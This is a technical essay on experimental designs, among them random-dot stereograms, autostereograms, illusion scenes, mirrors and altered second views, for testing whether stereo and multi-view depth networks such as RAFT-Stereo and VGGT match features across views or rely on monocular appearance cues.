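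The same example is the source of the 2020 paper's claim that DispNet, a direct-regression network, fails on random dots and that cost-volume networks pass easily. The only cost-volume network in the 2018 test was OpenStereoNet, which updates its weights after every frame. Its success doesn't show that a cost-volume network trained on ordinary scenes would pass with its weights fixed. The 2020 network had also trained on dots before its test.

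DispNet's failure is also hard to interpret, because the 2018 paper refers to the network it tested only as DispNet, which could mean the version with or without a correlation layer. Without that layer, DispNet must learn to match from scratch (*A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow*, 2015), so the missing comparison step could explain the failure. If the tested network did have the layer, it computed the comparisons but did not use them successfully on dots.

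That DispNet also did badly on street videos from KITTI, where 32.0% of its pixels had large errors, compared with 4.4% for OpenStereoNet. The 2020 paper lists only 4.34% for the correlation version on the KITTI 2015 benchmark. The good benchmark score and the failure on random-dot stereograms may therefore come from networks that were built or trained differently, which would weaken the argument that DispNet does well on street images by recognising scenery.

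Zhong and colleagues also mention black holes in the left images of their stereograms, where areas visible from one viewpoint are hidden from the other. These are the unfilled strips that step 4 of the construction is meant to prevent. They could reveal the outline of a hidden shape in a single image, and perhaps the size of the step in depth, since a larger step uncovers a wider strip. The holes alone probably wouldn't let a network get 97% of pixels within 3 pixels of the true disparity, but the experiment didn't rule out that they helped. One way to check would be to keep each left image and replace the right image with uncorrelated dots. If the network still recovered the shapes, it would be using the holes.

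### Networks trained on autostereograms

An autostereogram, familiar from the *Magic Eye* books, hides a stereogram in one picture. A strip of texture repeats across the page, and the distance between repeats varies with the depth of the hidden surface. Someone who focuses beyond the page lines up neighbouring repeats, one in each eye, and sees the surface. A network can recover the same depth by matching repeats within the image. This calculation is similar to cross-view matching, although it uses only one image, so autostereograms can test whether ordinary networks can learn this kind of matching.

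Zou, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *NeuralMagicEye*, trained networks to recover the hidden depth. They rendered depth maps of 3D objects from 55 categories, hid each one in a texture, and tested the networks on new objects and new textures. Some of the networks began with an extra layer that compares each position with its horizontal neighbours at a range of offsets s:

u(i, j, s) = Σ_k |x(i, j, k) − x(i, j − s, k)|,

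where i is the row, j the column and k the feature channel. The value is small when the texture repeats after s pixels, so this layer plays the part of a cost volume.

The extra layer helped, but networks without it also learned something. The depth-map accuracy of one design, U-Net, was 20.85 decibels without the layer and 23.88 with it. On depths scaled from 0 to 1, these scores correspond to typical errors of roughly 0.09 and 0.06. In another experiment, a network named the hidden object correctly 48.1% of the time without the layer and 66.8% with it. A network that received the depth map directly was correct 77.3% of the time.

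These results suggest that a network can match features across views without an explicit comparison step. If such a network fails on dots after training on street scenes, the street scenes may never have required it to match precisely. However, familiar shapes may have helped the networks, since one that had recovered half of a chair's outline could guess the rest.

Zou and colleagues also found that a network can recover hidden depth from an image in which people see none. They started from a desired depth map and adjusted the pixels of an image until a trained network produced that map. The resulting image had no clear repeating pattern, but networks with different designs still recovered the correct shape. They apparently used some signal other than the repetition that people rely on. A correct depth map is therefore most reliable as evidence of matching when the experimenter built the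 stimulus by a known rule and did not optimise it for the network.

### Whether dots are too unfamiliar

The main objection to random-dot tests is that the patterns look nothing like the images that models learn from. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) notes that DUSt3R, MASt3R, VGGT and Pi3 trained on large collections of natural scenes. Their early layers may turn random dots into meaningless features, so a model could fail the test even if it can match features well in photographs. The objection applies only to failures, since a model that finds the square in the dots has clearly matched them.

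One reply is to keep the hidden square and disparities the same but start with a texture closer to that of photographs, then move gradually towards random dots. Yankelevsky, Shvartz and colleagues (2015), in *Depth Perception in Autostereograms*, made suitable patterns for a study of human vision. They used noise whose power at spatial frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. With β = 0, power is equal at all frequencies, as in random dots. Natural images are close to β = 1, where broad patches of light and dark are stronger. Noise with β = 1 has the overall balance of coarse and fine detail found in a photograph but no objects or perspective.

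The study's 15 participants identified smooth hidden surfaces at least 99% of the time at every setting, though they were slowest with the β = 0 texture. If a network succeeded at β = 1 and got steadily worse towards β = 0, unfamiliarity would be a reasonable explanation. If it failed at every setting, that explanation would be weaker, though the noise still lacks the edges and objects of a real photograph.

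The gradual change makes matching harder as well as making the images less familiar. Broad patches still overlap when the estimated disparity is slightly wrong, which helps a network that starts with a rough estimate and refines it. Single-pixel dots don't provide this help, and they vanish if the network shrinks the image. Running a block matcher on the same images would show whether a usable match remains, and running a version of the network's search on raw brightness would show how much of the difficulty comes from the search.

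The textures also need checking for cues that reveal the hidden shape without depth. Yankelevsky and colleagues hid letters in some of their autostereograms and noticed a ripple that could have revealed the letter to someone who saw no depth. They fixed this by placing the letters on a smoothly curved background.

Experimenters can also train the model briefly on random-dot stereograms so that the dots are no longer unfamiliar, but this training may itself teach the model to match. Zhong and colleagues' 200 epochs on 1,800 pairs amount to 360,000 presentations, which is enough to teach a good deal. To separate the two possibilities, the experimenter can give identical training to a control model that has the same architecture but starts with random weights. If the pretrained model passes after 500 pairs and the control needs 50,000, the pretrained model probably already had most of what it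 needed. If both need about 50,000, the pretrained model's eventual success is weak evidence of what it could do before the training.

Pretraining also provides general features, such as edge detectors, that speed up learning, and these could explain even a large difference. A model pretrained on single photographs would be a better control because it would have those features but no experience comparing views.

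Nobody appears to have published a random-dot test of DUSt3R, VGGT or Depth Anything 3, and the 2020 experiment seems to be the most recent one on a trained stereo network. The test would need some changes for multi-view models. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* resized its images to 518 pixels before giving them to the models, which would turn a stereogram twice that width with single-pixel dots mostly grey. The experimenter should therefore draw the pattern at the final size, with dots several pixels wide. VGGT also divides images into 14-pixel patches, so the tests should include depth steps larger than the 4 pixels used here.

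These models also estimate the cameras, so a predicted wall distance other than 5.0 m is not necessarily a failure. The better criterion is whether the depth map contains a step in the shape of the square, because the model could get that outline only by comparing the two images.

### From dots to ordinary scenes

Passing a random-dot test shows that a model can match features across views, but not that it relies on matching when single-image cues are available, because the dots contain no such cues. Suppose two networks both take a weighted average of a disparity from matching and a disparity from familiar size. In a street scene, one gives matching a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. On dots, neither has a size estimate, so both use matching alone and correctly estimate 24 pixels. Now suppose they see an unusually small car, whose size suggests a disparity of 5 pixels although its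 true disparity is 7. The first network estimates 6.8 pixels and the second 5.2, even though they scored the same on dots.

People can also use either matching or single-image cues without the other. Someone who sees the hidden square in a stereogram by matching the two eyes' images can still judge depth in a photograph, where matching doesn't help. About 5% of people cannot see depth in random-dot stereograms because of disorders of binocular vision, but they can still judge depth from perspective, occlusion and familiar size.

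Making the disparity of the dots increase down the image, as it does on a flat road, would bring the stimulus closer to ordinary scenes and provide a fairer test of networks that use perspective to decide where to search. A hidden square could then have 2 pixels more disparity than the road around it, and each image would still contain only random dots. A network that had only learned which disparity goes with each row would predict a smooth road, while one that used the row to guide its search and then matched the dots would also detect the square.

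## Scenes where matching and appearance disagree

Experimenters can test how much a model relies on matching when other cues are available by creating a cue conflict, in which matching and monocular cues indicate different depths. The model's depth estimate shows which type of cue it used or how it combined the two.

A picture of a hole on a flat wall is a simple case. Suppose a stereo camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m faces a wall 2 m away. A large print on the wall uses perspective and shading to look like an opening whose back is 4 m from the camera. Because the print is flat on the wall, every point of it has a disparity of 50 pixels, the same as the wall around it. The back of a real opening would have a disparity of 25 pixels. A block matcher outputs 50 across the print, while a single-image model that treats the opening as real outputs close to 25.

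### The cue weight

Many models will output something in between, which a single number can describe. Define the cue weight w by

predicted disparity = w × matched disparity + (1 − w) × disparity suggested by appearance.

If the model outputs 30 pixels, then 30 = 50w + 25(1 − w), which gives w = 0.2. The output is a fifth of the way from the apparent disparity of 25 pixels to the true disparity of 50 pixels. However, the weight depends on the units. The same output corresponds to a depth of 3.33 m, which is a third of the way from the apparent depth of 4 m to the true depth of 2 m, so w would be 0.33 if we defined it in metres.

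A model that never outputs an intermediate value could also average 30 pixels over the whole print, for example by outputting 50 pixels on a fifth of it and 25 on the rest. The experimenter therefore has to look at the distribution of the estimates as well as their average.

The formula also needs the disparity that the model under test infers from appearance, which can't be observed directly. A separate monocular model gives only a substitute, since two models may infer different disparities from the same print. Changing one cue at a time avoids this problem. If the experimenter raises the print's disparity from 50 to 52 pixels by shifting it in the right image, a model with w = 0.2 should raise its estimate by 0.4 pixels. If the experimenter then swaps the print for one of a shallower opening, which suggests 30 pixels instead of 25, the estimate should rise by 0.8 × 5 = 4 pixels. If the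 two measured weights don't add up to 1, something else is influencing the output, perhaps a tendency to place the middle of an image at a typical distance.

### Reliability weighting in people

Psychologists use the same formula to describe how people combine cues. Suppose matching and appearance give independent estimates with random errors, whose standard deviations are σ_m and σ_a. The weighted average with the smallest error then has

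w = (1/σ_m²) / (1/σ_m² + 1/σ_a²).

With σ_m = 1 pixel and σ_a = 2 pixels, the best w is 0.8. The combined estimate has an error of 0.89 pixels, which is smaller than the error of either cue alone.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion*, tested this rule on people who judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch. Adding noise to the visual display shifted their judgments towards touch by roughly the amount the rule predicts. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) applied the rule to two depth cues in *Slant from Texture and Disparity Cues*. They measured how well observers could distinguish slants using each cue alone, predicted the cue weights from those measurements, and compared the predictions with judgments of surfaces on which the cues disagreed. Observers gave disparity less weight at greater distances, where it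 is less precise, and at steeper slants, where texture is more informative.

A similar experiment would work on a vision model. The experimenter would use random-dot stereograms to measure the model's error from matching alone and, if the model accepts one image, single photographs to measure its error from appearance alone. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the experimenter would have to measure errors across many scenes instead of repeated trials. The measured w could then be judged against the predicted one.

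That standard depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose matching is accurate to 1 pixel and appearance gives depth to within about 10%. At a baseline of 0.1 m, a surface 4 m away has a disparity of 25 pixels, so a 10% error is about 2.5 pixels and the best w is 0.86. At a baseline of 2 cm, the disparity is 5 pixels, a 10% error is 0.5 pixels, and the best w falls to 0.2. A weight of 0.2 would be reasonable for a camera with that shorter baseline, but it is much too low for the one facing the wall.

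Low contrast also makes matching less reliable, because the differences between patches in a faded print or a dim room may be no larger than the camera's noise. Gravel favours matching because each patch has a distinctive pattern, while a floor of identical square tiles favours appearance because it produces several equally good matches and a very clear perspective cue. Since w depends on such conditions, a curve of w against contrast or baseline is more informative than a single value.

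The averaging rule also assumes that both cues are roughly right. If one indicates 2 m and the other 4 m, averaging them puts a surface where there is nothing, and a well-designed system should discard one of them. A print that suggests a disparity of 48 pixels on a wall with a disparity of 50 is therefore better for testing how a model averages cues. The print of the hole is more useful for finding out which cue the model follows when the two strongly disagree.

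### Flat patterns that look like holes

In *Stereo Anywhere*, Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) built MonoTrap, a dataset of 26 real scenes much like the wall with the print. The scenes contain flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. The researchers photographed the scenes with a calibrated stereo camera and measured the true depth with LiDAR, a sensor that uses reflected laser light.

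The Stereo Anywhere network extends RAFT-Stereo with depth maps that Depth Anything 2 produces from each image separately. It computes the usual table of matching scores from image features, and a second table that compares surface orientations taken from the two monocular depth maps. Its starting estimate is the left monocular depth map, rescaled to pixels of disparity, whereas RAFT-Stereo starts from zero. On a picture of a hole, this estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and later updates have to correct it.

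| Model | Mean relative depth error | Pixels within 5% of true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 2 | 27.9% | 19.4% |
| DepthPro | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.0% | 77.1% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.5% | 80.3% |

The first two models take a single image. Bartolomei and colleagues fitted their outputs to the true depths before scoring them, using a method that ignores outliers. With an ordinary least-squares fit instead, their errors were 53.5% and 47.8%. So the monocular models did poorly even with help that the stereo networks did not receive.

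RAFT-Stereo could also have relied on single-image depth cues, since its context encoder processes the left image. Its low error suggests that it relied mostly on matching features across the two views. It was trained only on SceneFlow, a set of synthetic stereo pairs, so it did not need training on illusions to do this.

Stereo Anywhere did slightly better than RAFT-Stereo, despite its poor starting point. Bartolomei and colleagues conclude that the network can ignore monocular depth when that depth is unreliable. But the improvement may come from parts of the images outside the illusory patterns. In their examples, ordinary stereo networks make errors near the left border and on surfaces without texture, where monocular depth can help. The published scores do not separate the illusory patterns from their surroundings, so they don't give a cue weight for either network.

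### VGGT and DUSt3R on pictures and screens

MonoTrap's published results include no feed-forward multi-view models, but the illusion test by Yao and colleagues includes two. Its dataset, 3D-Visual-Illusion, has 617 real test frames from 72 scenes. As with MonoTrap, a stereo camera took the images and a LiDAR sensor supplied the true depths.

VGGT had a mean disparity error of 6.16 pixels and DUSt3R had 6.74, both higher than the 5.81 of Depth Anything 2, which uses only one image. RAFT-Stereo's error was 1.62 pixels, and four other stereo networks had errors between 1.58 and 2.41. Yao and colleagues infer that VGGT and DUSt3R are strongly biased towards monocular cues.

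One reason for caution is that it is unclear which of the compared models were fine-tuned on the dataset. The main text describes fine-tuning "the models" on its 178,912 training frames, which could mean every network in the comparison. The supplement describes fine-tuning a single model, and its implementation details cover only Yao and colleagues' own system. If RAFT-Stereo was also fine-tuned, training on illusions might explain some of its advantage.

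Other results suggest that fine-tuning on illusion frames was not the main reason for RAFT-Stereo's low error. The version that Bartolomei and colleagues tested on MonoTrap had no such fine-tuning, and its mean relative depth error of 5% is close to the 4% that Yao and colleagues report on their illusions. Both groups also tested RAFT-Stereo on Booster, the dataset of shiny and transparent objects. Yao and colleagues found errors above 2 pixels on 17.6% of pixels, and Bartolomei and colleagues found them on 17.8%, using the version trained only on SceneFlow. Fine-tuning on so many illusion frames would probably have produced a larger difference between the two groups' results. If VGGT was the model that received the extra training, its high error would be even stronger evidence that it does not rely on matching.

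A more serious problem for the comparison is that VGGT's depth has no absolute scale, and Yao and colleagues do not describe how they chose one for VGGT or DUSt3R. Their results for other models show that the choice can matter a lot. Metric3D, DepthPro and one version of Depth Anything 2 estimate depth in metres from a single image, and their mean errors fell by 54%, 64% and 68% when the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the true depths. A poor scale could therefore account for much of VGGT's 6.16-pixel error. On a bare wall with no illusion and a true disparity of 50 pixels, a 12% error in scale produces an error of 6 pixels.

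Another pair of scores is consistent with this explanation. VGGT and Depth Anything 2 have almost equal mean relative depth errors, at 0.13 and 0.14, but VGGT puts only 78.5% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 92.9% for Depth Anything 2. An incorrect scale in some scenes could cause this difference by pushing whole images just outside the limit, but so could errors on the pictures themselves.

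The results are therefore good evidence that RAFT-Stereo follows matches on flat pictures, but much weaker evidence that VGGT follows appearance. VGGT can also be tested without choosing a scale. If a wall faces the camera directly, matching predicts the same disparity inside the picture as on the bare wall beside it, whatever the unit. For the print of the hole, the ratio of picture disparity to wall disparity is 50/50 = 1 under matching and 25/50 = 0.5 under appearance. A predicted ratio of 0.6 would give w = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The stored depth maps from the existing test would be enough to calculate this.

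If VGGT's weight on matching, w, turned out to be low, the camera might be part of the reason. The two lenses of the ZED Mini, the stereo camera in this test, are only about 6 cm apart, so the disparities are small. Dedicated stereo networks can measure small disparities precisely, but a transformer that divides images into 14-pixel patches may measure them less precisely. Photographing the same pictures with cameras 30 cm apart would help show whether the short baseline is responsible. If w rose sharply, VGGT would be giving matching more weight where it is more reliable. If w stayed near zero at every baseline, the case for a general bias towards appearance would be much stronger.

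### Mirrors and glass

Yao and colleagues state in their published abstract that illusions also cause serious errors in binocular depth estimation. The stereo networks did fairly well on flat pictures and screens but much worse on mirrors and glass, where an accurate match can give the wrong depth.

Suppose a mirror hangs 2 m from the camera and a lamp stands 1 m in front of the mirror. The lamp's reflection appears 1 m behind the glass, 3 m from the camera, and shifts between the two images exactly as a real lamp at 3 m would. With the camera from the earlier example, the mirror's surface has a disparity of 50 pixels and the reflection has a disparity of 33. The benchmark uses the mirror's surface as ground truth, so a model that matches the reflection perfectly has an error of 17 pixels. If a model instead recognises the frame and fills in a flat surface, it scores well without matching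 anything inside the frame.

A window can cause even larger errors. If the pane is 2 m away and the wall behind it is 10 m away, a network that matches the wall outputs a disparity of 10 pixels instead of the pane's 50.

Yao and colleagues tested this reverse conflict on Booster and reported results for transparent regions separately. The table gives their mean disparity errors in pixels and, in brackets, the share of pixels with an error above 3 pixels.

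| Model | Transparent regions | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 2 | 7.19 (69.0%) | 2.91 (35.1%) |
| DUSt3R | 8.69 (64.0%) | 3.34 (32.6%) |
| VGGT | 10.78 (65.1%) | 3.32 (21.3%) |
| RAFT-Stereo | 9.55 (59.4%) | 3.13 (10.7%) |
| Fusion system by Yao and colleagues | 7.32 (47.8%) | 1.76 (6.5%) |

On transparent regions, RAFT-Stereo has fewer large errors than Depth Anything 2 but a higher mean error. When it is wrong, it tends to be wrong by more, as we would expect if it sometimes matches the scene behind the glass. The advantage it has on flat pictures largely disappears on transparent regions, which fits the view that it relies heavily on matching.

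VGGT's mean error on transparent regions is higher than that of either Depth Anything 2 or RAFT-Stereo. VGGT may have matched points seen through the glass, or it may have mistaken the background for the nearest surface from appearance alone, as single-image models can. Yao and colleagues observe that a monocular model may estimate the depth of either a mirror's surface or the scene reflected in it. When it estimates the reflected scene, matching and appearance give the same wrong answer, so the two cues no longer conflict.

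An experimenter should therefore choose mirrors where a monocular model finds the surface, then check the direction of the tested model's errors. Overestimated depth indicates reliance on appearance if the scene is the print of the hole, and reliance on matching if it is one of these mirrors. A model that tends to overestimate depth would make both errors, so the two tests together are more convincing than either alone. Benchmarks that report only the size of an error omit its direction.

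Knowing that a surface is glass can help a model choose which cue to rely on. Yao and colleagues' system asks its vision-language model whether the image contains transparent or reflective objects, but not whether it contains deceptive pictures. They explain that misleading textures are too varied and complex to describe precisely in words. This may be why the system outperformed RAFT-Stereo on glass but not on the flat illusions.

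Stereo Anywhere also does much better than RAFT-Stereo on Booster, although it was trained only on synthetic scenes without surfaces like those in Booster. Its error exceeds 2 pixels at 9.0% of pixels, compared with 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo, and its mean error is 1.21 pixels, compared with 3.59. On LayeredFlow, a set of 400 image pairs with transparent objects, its mean error is 11.20 pixels, compared with 19.27 for RAFT-Stereo.

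The design includes a hand-written rule for mirrors. When the monocular depth estimate appears reliable and is nearer than the network's initial estimate, the rule reduces the matching scores for points behind the monocular surface. It could misfire on a painting of a box that seems to stick out from a wall, because the painted box would look nearer than the wall. The MonoTrap examples that Bartolomei and colleagues describe, such as holes and false windows, make surfaces look further away, so they don't test this case.

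### How training sets the weight

A network can learn when a cue is unreliable only if its training includes cases where that cue is wrong. SceneFlow contains few cases where matching is wrong, and Bartolomei and colleagues explain that a network trained on it without further changes would not use the monocular information. They therefore created conflicts artificially in either the matching cost table or the monocular one, by moving the peaks in parts of the table to the wrong disparity, adding noise, or inserting a false peak at zero. They sometimes replaced the monocular depth map with the true depths.

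These changes, together with the mirror rule, reduced the share of pixels with errors above 2 pixels on Booster from 11.3% to 9.0%. The published comparison adds both at once, so it doesn't show how much the artificial conflicts contributed.

A simpler experiment also shows how much the balance depends on training. When Bartolomei and colleagues gave monocular depth to RAFT-Stereo's context encoder without retraining the network, the share of pixels with errors above 2 pixels rose from 11.2% to 15.0% on Middlebury, a set of ordinary indoor scenes. After retraining with the same monocular information, the share fell to 9.6%, which shows that the network had to learn how to use it.

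In *Learning Stereo from Single Images*, Watson, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2020) trained stereo networks on image pairs synthesised from single photographs using monocular depth estimates. The networks did not repeat all the errors in those estimates.

Suppose a monocular model wrongly assigns 25 pixels of disparity to the print of the hole in a photograph of the wall. The program builds a right image by shifting each pixel of the photograph by its assigned disparity, so the print moves by 25 pixels. That disparity is correct for the new pair, even though it is wrong for the real wall. A network that learns to match this pair therefore learns nothing false about matching, and it can still find the true disparity of 50 pixels in a real stereo pair of the wall.

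The network could also reduce its training error by learning to imitate the monocular model, because the correct answer for each synthetic pair came from the left image. Choosing the overall scale at random for each pair makes imitation less useful, because the network then can't infer the scale from a single image. Yao and colleagues also synthesise pairs from web videos, but their program chooses the largest scale that keeps about 90% of pixels inside the image. That scale depends on the left image's depth map, so a network could in principle learn to predict it from the left image alone.

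Their program does correct the depth of the illusions before building the pair. It fits a plane to the disparities of the surrounding surface and extends that plane across the picture. This works without knowing the camera's focal length or baseline because a flat surface in space is also flat in disparity. Dividing the equation of a plane, αx + βy + γz + δ = 0, by z gives

α(x/z) + β(y/z) + γ + δ/z = 0.

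The terms x/z and y/z depend linearly on the pixel's position, and 1/z is proportional to disparity, so the result is still the equation of a plane. For the wall, the program would replace the disparity of 25 pixels inside the print with the 50-pixel disparity of the plaster around it. The corrected pair then gives a network a training example in which matching is right and the apparent hole is wrong. The network may also learn to recognise a picture frame or a screen as flat from the left image alone, so its success on similar illusions would not prove that it had matched features between the two images.

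Training on real image pairs with monocular labels can have the opposite effect. If the monocular model assigns a disparity of 25 pixels to the print but the disparity between the real images is 50, training penalises a network for matching correctly. Depth Anything 3's labels from its single-image teacher could contain such errors, since adjusting a label's overall scale would not flatten a hole that the teacher predicted in a poster. If such errors are common in the training data, they could lower the model's cue weight on pictures and screens even when its features are good enough to match them.

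## Changing or withholding the second view

An experimenter can also change only the right image of an ordinary stereo pair, which avoids the specially made scenes that random dots and pictures of holes require. Any change in the left image's depth map must then come from the right image. A network that uses only monocular cues in the left image will output the same map every time, while a network that matches features will respond differently to different changes.

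### Six changes to a stereo pair

The table gives the predictions for a stereo network that outputs a disparity map for the left image.

| Change | Network that only matches | Network that only uses the left image |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copy of the left image as the right image | Disparity of 0 everywhere | No change |
| Use an unrelated photograph as the right image | Noise or a featureless default | No change |
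| Swap left and right | Failure, because the true disparities are negative | A normal map of the image now on the left |
| Cut the right image into blocks and shuffle them | Errors wherever a block has moved | No change |
| Double the baseline | Every disparity doubles | No change |
| Move one region 5 pixels left in the right image | Disparity rises by 5 pixels in that region | No change |

The easiest change is to replace the right image with a copy of the left. Every pixel then matches at a disparity of 0, which would put everything in a living room at infinity. A network that outputs 0 anyway must be following its matches. If a sofa with a normal disparity of 50 pixels comes out at 40, the output has moved a fifth of the way to 0, so the cue weight on matching is 0.2.

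Replacing the second view with a copy of the first is less useful for testing VGGT. Two identical photographs imply a baseline of zero, so the model does best to infer depth from appearance. A normal depth map from this pair therefore doesn't show that VGGT ignores matches in other pairs.

Results from an unrelated photograph are harder to interpret, even for a stereo network. If the right image shows a beach instead of the living room and the network still outputs a good depth map of the room, it may always ignore the right image, or it may switch to monocular cues only when it finds no matches. *A Practical Stereo Depth System for Smart Glasses* (2022) describes a network designed to do the latter. Its middle layers receive both the matching scores and one of the images, so they can use monocular cues where matching is weak or impossible. A bad map is also only weak evidence that the network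 relies on matching, since the training data probably never paired a living room with a beach.

Shuffled blocks keep the colours and textures of the room but destroy its layout. If a model does better with them than with the beach image, it is using the general content of the second image, perhaps the type of room. The experimenter can also shuffle blocks only within their own rows. This gives each block a new disparity, which a matching network should output if it is within the network's search range.

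Swapping the left and right images turns a disparity of 50 pixels into −50, which a cost volume covering 0 to 191 pixels doesn't include. Mirroring both swapped images is a good control because it reverses the sign again, so the pair has normal disparities, and each image keeps its monocular cues. A matching network should fail on the swapped pair and recover on the mirrored one, while a monocular network should do about equally well on both. For VGGT, swapping only changes which camera defines the coordinate system.

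Changing the baseline requires new photographs or a renderer, but it is a good way to detect a network that has learned which disparity goes with which row of a road. If the cameras on the car described earlier are 1 m apart instead of 0.5 m, the disparity of a road pixel doubles from 50 pixels to 100. A network that relies on the learned rule will still output 50, and converting this with the new baseline puts the road twice as far away as it is. *StereoGenBench* (Cui, Qiao and Jacobs, 2026) provides synthetic scenes with several controlled baselines. Its purpose is to evaluate programs that generate stereo images, but similar scenes would suit this test.

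Models that don't output metres can be tested with the ratio of the predicted distance between the cameras to the predicted depth. Doubling the baseline should double this ratio, while the correct depth map stays the same up to scale. *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* (2026) relies on this ratio to recover distances in metres from π³ (Pi3), a multi-view model whose output has arbitrary units. If π³ places two lenses 0.05 units apart and they are actually 6 cm apart, one unit is 1.2 m, so a wall 2 units away is 2.4 m away. However, the ratio mainly tests the camera estimates, and a model could get it right while taking the shape of its depth map from one image.

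### Moving one region

The most informative change is a small displacement, because the size and direction of the response can be calculated in advance. With f = 1000 pixels and B = 0.1 m, a cushion 2 m away has a disparity of 50 pixels and a bookcase 4 m away has a disparity of 25. If the experimenter shifts the whole right image 5 pixels left, the disparities become 55 and 30, so a model that matches features should move the cushion to 100 / 55 = 1.82 m and the bookcase to 100 / 30 = 3.33 m. These are reductions of 9% and 17%. A model that uses the second image only to set the overall scale would change both depths by the same percentage, and a purely monocular model would change neither.

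This uniform shift is a fair test of a stereo network, which takes the arrangement of the cameras as given, but a poor test of DUSt3R or VGGT, which estimate that arrangement themselves. Turning a camera by 0.29° shifts everything near the centre of its image by about 5 pixels, whatever its depth, so these models can attribute the shift to a small rotation and leave the depth map unchanged. The rotation would shift points at the edge of a 1000-pixel-wide image by about 6.25 pixels instead of 5, so a model could rule it out only by measuring differences of about a pixel.

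Moving only the cushion rules out camera rotation as an explanation, because no rotation can shift the cushion by 5 pixels and leave the bookcase and walls where they were. If nothing in the room has moved between the photographs, the cushion must be nearer. The ratio of cushion depth to bookcase depth should then fall from 0.50 to 0.45, which the experimenter can check without knowing the model's units.

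To shift the cushion 5 pixels to the left in the right image, a renderer can bring it forward to 1.82 m and shrink it by 9%, so that it fills the same pixels in the left image as before. The left image then changes only slightly, in its shadows, and the right image is a correct view of a possible room. Cutting the cushion out of the right image and pasting it 5 pixels to the left would instead leave a gap on one side and hide some of the sofa on the other.

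Two controls make the result more convincing:

- **The opposite direction.** Moving the cushion 5 pixels right in the right image should lower its disparity to 45 pixels and put it at 2.22 m. If the model is responding to damaged edges, its error is likely to have the same sign both times.
- **A vertical move.** Moving the cushion 5 pixels down takes it off its epipolar lines, and no depth can account for that. If the estimate changes as much as it did for the sideways move, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance and not to disparity.

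Such controls are necessary because a stereo network's output can change drastically when no matching points have moved. In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) calculated how each pixel's brightness affected a network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increased the error. On KITTI 2015, the share of pixels with large errors rose from 3.3% to 97.3% for PSMNet, from 1.2% to 59.9% for DeepPruner, and from 1.3% to 42.1% for AANet. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. Repeating the adjustment over many steps corrupted the output even in well-textured regions, where the correct match is clear. Perturbing only one of the two images also increased the error, but by less.

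PSMNet, the least robust of the three, stacks left and right features and has to learn how to compare them. DeepPruner and AANet compute the similarity of features directly, which Wong and colleagues believe makes them more robust. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence for this explanation. Their failures don't show that they rely on monocular cues, because the perturbations could have damaged the features that the networks match.

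### One view against two

Multi-view models usually accept a single photograph, so an experimenter can also withhold the second image and measure how much worse the depth map becomes. *Benchmarking Stereo Geometry Estimation in the Wild*, a 2026 comparison of stereo, single-image and multi-view models, tested five multi-view models with one image and with two. In the two-image test, each model received the left and right images of a stereo pair but no camera information, and the benchmark scored only its depth for the left image.

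The benchmark has separate scores for scale and relative depth. The table gives the mean relative error after correcting for overall scale. It then gives the scale ratio on real scenes, which shows how far the model's units are from metres and is ideally 1.

| Model | Error on real scenes, one view → two | Error on synthetic scenes, one view → two | Scale ratio, one view → two |
|---|---|---|---|
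| DUSt3R | 19.4% → 17.6% | 20.1% → 14.0% | 24.36 → 25.13 |
| MASt3R | 16.3% → 14.0% | 16.6% → 9.9% | 2.26 → 2.31 |
| MapAnything | 16.8% → 16.1% | 12.2% → 11.3% | 1.26 → 1.25 |
| Pi3 | 14.9% → 13.2% | 10.1% → 6.8% | 12.10 → 12.46 |
| VGGT | 15.2% → 14.1% | 8.4% → 6.9% | 14.04 → 14.18 |

The second view reduced the relative error of every model but hardly affected scale. This is evidence that the models do not take the whole shape of the scene from one image and use the other only to set its size. A model that did so would not have improved once the benchmark corrected for scale.

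The lack of improvement in scale is expected, because the geometry of photographs from unknown positions doesn't determine scale. VGGT's ratio of 14 probably reflects its unit of depth rather than an error in the usual sense. That unit is the average distance of a scene's points from the first camera, so the ratio is about right if the average is 14 m. When the benchmark used whole videos, VGGT's ratio rose to 93, presumably because a moving camera records points much further from where it started.

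*Geometric Distillation from Rectified Stereo* (2026) says that models such as DUSt3R and MASt3R estimate scale robustly from several views and lose that ability when given only one. The benchmark results conflict with this claim, since both models' scale ratios were slightly worse with two views than with one. A known baseline between the cameras does help with scale, at least on synthetic scenes, where the stereo network FoundationStereo had a ratio of 1.04.

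Adding a second view reduces relative depth error by 4% to 14% on real scenes and 8% to 40% on synthetic scenes, compared with using one view. MASt3R, which extends DUSt3R by also outputting local features for matching, improved the most on both. This fits the view that better matching makes a second image more useful, although MASt3R also had more room to improve than VGGT or Pi3.

It is hard to say how large the gain should be for a model that relies heavily on matching. On KITTI, VGGT's error fell from 9.1% to 8.3%, which closed only about a quarter of the gap to FoundationStereo's 5.9%. But on BotanicGarden, another real dataset, FoundationStereo's error was 37.7%, compared with 20.3% for VGGT from a single image. A dedicated stereo network is therefore not a reliable measure of what matching can contribute in every scene.

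The one-view score may also underestimate how well the model can use single-image cues. *UniT* (2026), which presents its own multi-view model, notes that models that process all their images together often train on at least two frames at a time. A single photograph is then an unfamiliar input, and adding a second might help merely by making the input more like those used in training. Giving the model two copies of the same photograph would provide the usual number of images without adding information, although identical pairs may be unfamiliar too.

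Rotating the camera without moving it is a more natural control. The second photograph then shows some new scenery, which could help a model recognise the type of place and judge its depth from appearance. But the disparity between the photographs doesn't depend on depth, so matching can't help directly. If a rotated view reduces the error as much as a view from 10 cm to the side, matching may contribute little to the improvement in ordinary pairs.

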